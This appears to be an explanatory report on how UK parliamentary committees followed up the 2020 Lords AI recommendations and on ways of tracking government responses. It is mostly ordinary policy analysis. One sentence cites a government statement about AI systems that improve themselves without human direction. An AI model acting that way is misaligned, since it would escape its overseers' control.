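Most of the bodies that the committee wanted to coordinate have gone. The AI Council ended in 2023. The CDEI lost its advisory board that year, and the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. The Office for AI became part of the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Several of the 2020 recommendations therefore lost the organisation meant to carry them out. The committee had wanted a review of these bodies, but no evidence links the changes to its advice. They came after a wider reorganisation of departments and two changes of prime minister.

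The committee's request for a Chief Data Officer had a slower and more ambiguous result. None of the three people appointed in January 2021 to the Government Digital Service and the new Central Digital and Data Office had that title. By 2024 the Central Digital and Data Office had a government chief data officer, Craig Suckling. But the government had already promised to create the post, so the committee can claim at most to have reminded it to do so.

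In February 2026, it was still unclear who was responsible for the wider job that the committee had in mind for this officer. That month, Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether anyone was responsible for the ethics of AI across government. The exchange appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript of his evidence. Narayan answered that each department was responsible for its own ethics, while the Government Digital Service, under another minister, worked on common standards. He did not mention a chief data officer. When Onwurah asked what powers the service had to enforce those standards, he did not know and offered to write to the committee, much as Solloway had offered her grid in 2020.

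The responsibilities moved again that summer when Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, merged the science and technology department with the business department and returned "digital" to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presented the wider reorganisation as a way to build a "more strategic centre". In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), Ball thought Burnham had scattered technology policy across government.

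On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced to the Commons Liaison Committee a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. This came nearly six years after the Lords Liaison Committee had asked for one. The government had set up a Cabinet committee on science and technology in 2021, but its remit was much wider.

This is close to what the Lords recommended, but it is very hard to credit to them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives the new committee the task of unlocking the opportunities of AI "while managing it safely". It does not refer to the 2020 report, and it attributes the urgency to the speed of progress and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves without human direction, a danger absent from the 2020 recommendations. It is not yet clear whether Burnham's committee will take on the rest of the remit the Lords proposed.

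### Data trusts, skills and researchers

Data trusts got as far as pilots. By the 2022 debate, a project based at Cambridge was setting up trusts for health data and community data, and the Office for AI had put more than £1 million into two research projects, partly on using trusts for climate action. The idea then seems to have faded from central policy. The 2025 Action Plan favoured a National Data Library, which is meant to open public data to researchers and companies and does not depend on independent stewards. The Open Data Institute and the AI Council, which were already working on trusts in 2020, probably did more to bring about the pilots than the Lords did.

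The training scheme arrived late and in another form. In June 2025 the government and a group of technology companies pledged to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. A large programme to teach ordinary workers to use AI is roughly what the committee had in mind, but it came more than four years later, under a different party, and after chatbots had made AI available to most office workers. The spread of chatbots is a much more likely cause than the 2020 recommendation. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in 2026 that he was also responsible for a unit on the future of work.

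Britain joined Horizon in January 2024, which removed the main obstacle for researchers that Clement-Jones had named in 2022. Ministers had told the Lords in February 2021 that Britain would join, but a dispute with the EU over Northern Ireland, over which the committee had no influence, delayed this for nearly three years.

### Autonomous weapons

The Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022, as Parkinson had promised, along with a policy statement on the responsible use of AI. The statement ruled out weapons that identify and attack targets without appropriate human involvement. It did not define autonomous weapons, so the ministry's new AI centre began work without a definition, which the Lords had called the centre's first priority.

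The House then held the separate inquiry that Browne had wanted. In January 2023 it appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee, a special inquiry committee chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons. Browne and Clement-Jones were both members. Its report of December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, urged the government to adopt a working definition. The committee thought a definition could survive changes in technology, and said it would help Britain make policy and take part in international talks. The government replied in February 2024 that it did not intend to adopt one.

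Three Lords reports had now raised the problem in under six years. The first may have helped to end the old wording, although Britain's acceptance of a NATO definition explains the change equally well. The follow-up most plausibly influenced Parliament on this issue, by keeping it in front of peers who later spent most of a year on it.

### Standards, regulators and the law

The CDEI never published the two national frameworks. It helped write a standard for public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms, which grew out of a promise in the February 2021 reply. But the CDEI had already called for compulsory disclosure in November 2020, a few weeks before the Lords reported. The White Paper finally appeared in March 2023. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors, including fairness and transparency, but no new law to back them. These principles partly overlap with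 the frameworks, but they are for regulators to interpret and lack the practical detail that the committee wanted developers to have.

It is unclear whether the ICO ever taught its course. Governments later spent money on improving regulators' grasp of AI, starting with £10 million in February 2024. In 2026, Narayan mentioned a new fund for the same purpose and said that Ofcom, the communications regulator, had hired many more machine learning engineers. He still described regulators' capacity as "an ongoing area of concern".

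Onwurah also asked Narayan whether anyone had finished the search for gaps in the law, which the Liaison Committee had left to sector regulators. He said he had "not seen a single look" at gaps across AI as a whole. His department had found and acted on one gap, chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps.

Governments of both parties followed the committee's advice against a general AI law, and Narayan told MPs and peers that regulation remained "primarily sector-led". But ministers had held that view before the committee endorsed it, so the advice agreed with government policy more than it influenced ministers. Other parliamentary committees have since come to a different conclusion. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal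 landscape "patchy and confused", found that no single body coordinated regulation, and asked for comprehensive legislation. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including that the government has no statutory right of access to AI models and no power to stop a dangerous one.

Ministers have begun to add powers through other bills. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause, added to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Burnham conceded that the bill did not deal with the wider problems of AI, but said international principles should come before further national law. He hopes to agree them at the G20 summit in November 2027. As of 2 December 2026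 the government had no timetable for an AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

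## How other follow-up methods compare

The AI inquiry was the first of seven follow-ups that ended in a full report, according to the publications list of the House of Lords Liaison Committee.

| Subject | First report | Follow-up report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | April 2018 | December 2020 | 2 years 8 months |
| Political polling | April 2018 | December 2020 | 2 years 8 months |
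| Financial exclusion | March 2017 | April 2021 | 4 years 1 month |
| The Equality Act and disability | March 2016 | September 2021 | 5 years 5 months |
| Citizenship | April 2018 | March 2022 | 3 years 11 months |
| The Licensing Act | April 2017 | July 2022 | 5 years 3 months |
| Seaside towns | April 2019 | July 2023 | 4 years 3 months |

A long gap gives policies time to work, but the people who made the promises may have left by then. By the time the follow-up report on the Equality Act came out, the UK had held two general elections since the original inquiry and was on its third prime minister.

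Some of these inquiries found useful facts. The government had said that a group of ministers was leading its work on citizenship, but the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *The Ties that Bind* pointed out that the group had not met since 2019. Asking for the date of the last meeting was enough to establish this.

Letters then seem to have replaced full inquiries. Since the AI follow-up, at least twelve other special inquiry committees have had only an exchange of letters. The House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2023/24?* (2024) lists six of them, including those on youth unemployment and on democracy and digital technology. The House of Lords' *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* (2025) mentions letters on adult social care and on sport, but no full inquiry. In April 2026 Lord Gardiner of Kimble, McFall's successor, wrote to a minister about secondary education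 (*Letter from Lord Gardiner of Kimble to Georgia Gould OBE MP*, 2026).

Following up by letter is close to the method that the 2019 reform set out to improve. A letter takes little work and may be enough to establish whether the government has made an appointment or passed a law, but nobody questions the answer in public. The government may also reply late. In March 2026 the leader of the Lords said that the government had missed the recommended deadline for responding to 29 Lords committee reports since September 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026).

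The House could also have returned to AI by appointing a new special inquiry committee. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Agenda* (2025) lists "Artificial intelligence and Society" among seven shortlisted proposals for 2026. The Liaison Committee instead chose childhood vaccination, national resilience, numeracy and the Domestic Abuse Act from 41 suggestions (Hansard, 2025).

### Four other methods

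| Method | Who checks | When | Evidence | If little has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent committee | The committee that gave the advice, though its members change | Whenever it chooses | Letters and new hearings | Another hearing or report |
| Commons Public Accounts Committee | Departments report on themselves; auditors and MPs can test their claims | A reply, normally within two months, then regular updates | Departments' statements and audits | Senior officials may have to return and explain |
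| US Government Accountability Office | The auditors who gave the advice | At least once a year until they close the item | Documents from the agency | The item stays publicly open, and the agency must explain itself to Congress |
| Proposed public inquiries committee | Members of both Houses, with their own staff | From publication until somebody acts | A database, letters and hearings | The committee questions ministers |

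**Permanent committees.** The Commons science committee began an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022. In its interim report of August 2023, it set out twelve challenges, including bias, privacy and access to computing power, and urged the government to introduce an AI bill that autumn, but no bill followed. The committee took more evidence and revisited the challenges in its final report of May 2024. It judged the £10 million that ministers had promised regulators far too little, and worried that the government's new AI Safety Institute could not test some companies' models before release.

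The nine months between those reports compare well with the 32 months between the two Lords reports on AI. The committee also did not have to persuade anyone to let it continue. But Parliament dissolved for an election two days after the final report, and the chair, Greg Clark, left the Commons. Work on AI continued because the committee still existed after the election. Under Onwurah, it was still following up with the AI minister in September 2026, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

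Permanent committees in the Lords can do the same. The House of Lords reported that its Public Services Committee kept returning to the supply of medicines to patients at home until the government appointed a senior official to oversee it.

**The Public Accounts Committee.** This Commons committee examines how well the government spends money, and its follow-up is much more routine:

1. The National Audit Office, Parliament's independent auditor, investigates a subject.
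2. The committee questions the senior civil servants responsible and publishes a report.
3. The government answers each recommendation in a document called a Treasury Minute, stating whether it agrees and, if so, a target date.
4. The Treasury publishes regular updates on the recommendations still outstanding.

The auditors surveyed 87 public bodies about AI for a report in March 2024, and the committee published *Use of AI in Government* a year later. The committee's report found that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk outdated computer systems still had no funding for repairs. Departments had published only 33 records under the algorithmic transparency standard that the CDEI had helped to write. Anyone can repeat that count next year, so it is easier to verify than a minister's assurance that transparency is improving.

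A target date also lets the committee show that the government has missed a commitment. In September 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* noted that ministers had promised a substantive statement on a new compensation body by that summer and had not made one.

The dates do not ensure that the government acts quickly, though. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report*, the 22nd in its series, still covers recommendations from the 2017–19 parliamentary session. The entries give the government's own account of its progress, so they need checking too. The committee examines how well the government carries out a policy more than whether the policy is right. It could have pursued the unfilled post of Chief Data Officer, but would have been poorly suited to debating the definition of autonomous weapons.

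The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. It lists its recommendations on a public website, addresses each to a named official, and marks each as open or closed. Its auditors ask for evidence before closing a recommendation as implemented, and they can also close one as not implemented, which keeps failures on the record. By law, an agency must tell Congress within 180 days what it has done about a GAO report, and its annual budget request must report on recommendations open for more than a year.

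In December 2023 the GAO made 35 recommendations about AI to 19 agencies, after finding gaps and errors in their lists of AI systems. One was for the White House budget office to issue guidance on AI that a 2020 law had required by September 2021. The office issued it in March 2024. President Biden had ordered similar guidance about six weeks before the GAO reported, so although the auditors could confirm that the guidance had been issued, they had little basis for saying that their recommendation caused it.

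This method has the best records of the four because the people who decide whether an item is finished do not work for the agency concerned. But it depends on thousands of staff and on a legislature that controls agencies' budgets far more closely than the British Parliament does. The Lords could copy the public list without the staff or the budget control.

**A committee for public inquiries.** Ministers set up public inquiries after disasters and scandals. Like a special inquiry committee, a public inquiry disbands once it has reported. In 2017 the Institute for Government, a think tank, found that select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries held since 1990.

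The Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee, itself a special inquiry committee, studied the problem in 2024 under Lord Norton of Louth. It also checked whether the government had acted on a 2014 Lords report on the law governing inquiries. The government had accepted 19 of that report's 33 recommendations, but Norton told the House that, as far as his committee could tell, it had implemented none (Hansard's *Public Inquiries* (2025)).

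Norton's committee proposed a permanent committee of both Houses to monitor the recommendations that governments accept. The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) reproduces the proposal. The new committee would write to departments, question ministers and run a public tracker, perhaps with traffic-light grades. It would also look for failures common to several inquiries, which no single inquiry can do.

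By late 2026 neither House had created the new committee. The government said in February 2025 that this was a matter for Parliament. That July the Lords Liaison Committee acknowledged that the need for savings made a new committee difficult, and *Letter from Lord Gardiner of Kimble to Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025) raised the subject with Hillier, the chair of the Commons Liaison Committee. She replied in October that the existing Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC) planned to work on it, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of her reply, *Letter from the Chair to Lord Gardiner of Kimble* (2025). In December two ministers conceded that "too often inquiry recommendations have been made and accepted, but not implemented", as quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from The Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP* (2025), and pointed to a new online database of the government's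 responses.

PACAC held four hearings between June and November 2026. Its chair, Simon Hoare, said the job looked likely to fall to his committee. Hoare had experienced follow-up as a minister in 2024, when the Lords Liaison Committee wrote to him about a law on electoral registration.

Norton and Hoare disagreed about whether the work needed its own committee. In the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry (Stage 1)* (2026), Norton argued that a dedicated committee would build up institutional memory, stay focused on the task and have a name that victims recognised. Hoare thought getting the job done mattered more than what the committee was called. His plan would cost less and could start sooner. But existing committees have always been free to follow up inquiries, and the Institute for Government's count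 suggests that they seldom find the time. When an MP asked about the government's promised wider reforms, Norton said he would "keep asking". As a former chair, he would be pressing ministers personally, much as Tyler did before the Lords changed its procedure.

### What adoption rates measure

Benton and Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013) is the best-known study of whether governments follow committees' advice. They studied seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010, classified recommendations by the action requested, compared them with the government's replies and checked whether action followed. They also interviewed people from the committees and the government. The government accepted around 40% of the recommendations, and a similar share were implemented. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often, but about a third of those for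 significant changes also succeeded.

That result is more encouraging than many critics of select committees would expect. But a committee with a 60% acceptance rate does not necessarily have more influence than one with a 30% rate. Suppose ministers accept 60% of small requests and 30% of large ones, whoever makes them. A committee that makes 90 small requests and 10 large ones will score 57%, while one that makes 10 small requests and 90 large ones will score 33%, even though ministers treat both the same way. A committee could raise its score by making more small requests, such as for reviews and guidance.

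The GAO usually reports that agencies have carried out 70% to 80% of its recommendations within four years. Its auditors mostly recommend fixes to management and procedure, so the figure is a poor guide to how a Lords committee would do with the same powers.

An acceptance rate also counts every recommendation equally. As the House of Lords reported, the government accepted most of the AI in Weapon Systems Committee's recommendations, but its refusals included the working definition of autonomous weapons.

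The label "accepted" can be doubtful too. Norton's committee wanted a new parliamentary committee to scrutinise ministers' decisions not to hold inquiries. The Cabinet Office marked this "ACCEPT", but wrote that it was a matter for Parliament and promised only guidance and a further update. The claim that nothing had come of the 2014 report is also disputable, because the same document lists at least two of its recommendations as already implemented. These were to keep the contact details of former inquiry staff and to collect procedural documents, which is useful but unlikely to change how an inquiry turns out.

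Benton and Russell thought that counting what happened to each recommendation misses much of a committee's influence. Committees also draw attention to neglected subjects, supply evidence for other people's arguments and make officials consider how a decision would look at a hearing. These effects are real but hard to measure, so a committee can claim them with little risk of being contradicted. A careful count is still useful, as long as nobody treats the total as a score for the committee's overall influence.

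### Recommendations that somebody can check

A recommendation is much easier to check if it names the body that must act, sets a date and describes a result that an outsider could see. The 2020 request for a training course from the ICO by July 2021 did all three. The request for national ethical standards named the CDEI and described a publication but set no date, so no one could show that the CDEI was late. Similarly, ministers could say almost indefinitely that work on data trusts was speeding up.

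These features are not enough by themselves. The named body may disappear, as the CDEI did, so a committee should also say which minister is responsible if that happens. A government can also follow a recommendation's wording without achieving its purpose. An MP told PACAC that two former members of the inquiry into child sexual abuse had complained in 2026 that ministers had weakened a duty to report abuse until it was ineffective, while claiming to have implemented it in full. Stating a measure's purpose would help later readers judge such a dispute. Some advice is also worth giving even though nobody can put a date on it, and a committee that avoided every such subject would be of little use, though its work would be easy to audit.

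An outside policy researcher can do much of this checking without formal powers. Patient Safety Learning's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* (2026) describes a record that the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice has built of the government's progress on the Covid inquiry's recommendations. The government also keeps its own record, the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), which it last updated on 27 November 2026. Readers can compare the two to see where they differ.

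For AI policy, a researcher could work like this:

1. Copy the exact words of each recommendation and reply, and split any that contain several requests.
2. Write down who must act, by when, and what would count as done, before looking for the answer. This makes it harder to mark generously afterwards.
3. Look for evidence beyond the department's own account, such as job appointments, published registers and replies to freedom of information requests. An MP or peer can also put a written question to a minister.
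4. Record whether the action is done, partly done, not done or unknown, with the date of the check. Note separately who else was asking for it and whether ministers had already planned it.
5. Send the committee's staff a page or two before a relevant hearing, with a few questions that have factual answers.

A good question to ask a minister, based on the 2020 report, would be how many staff at regulators had taken the ICO's course, if it ever ran. A minister who does not know can promise to write, and the researcher can then check whether the letter arrives. A broader question about how the government is improving regulators' skills invites a list of programmes. Ministers gave the Lords such a list in 2021 when the subject was jobs.

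Timing matters as much as content because committees plan their questions around hearings and calls for evidence. One such call opened in September 2026, when a group of Commons committee chairs began reviewing the purpose of select committees, according to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026). If a special inquiry committee has closed, the researcher would have to approach its former chair, the Lords Liaison Committee or a permanent committee that covers the same subject.
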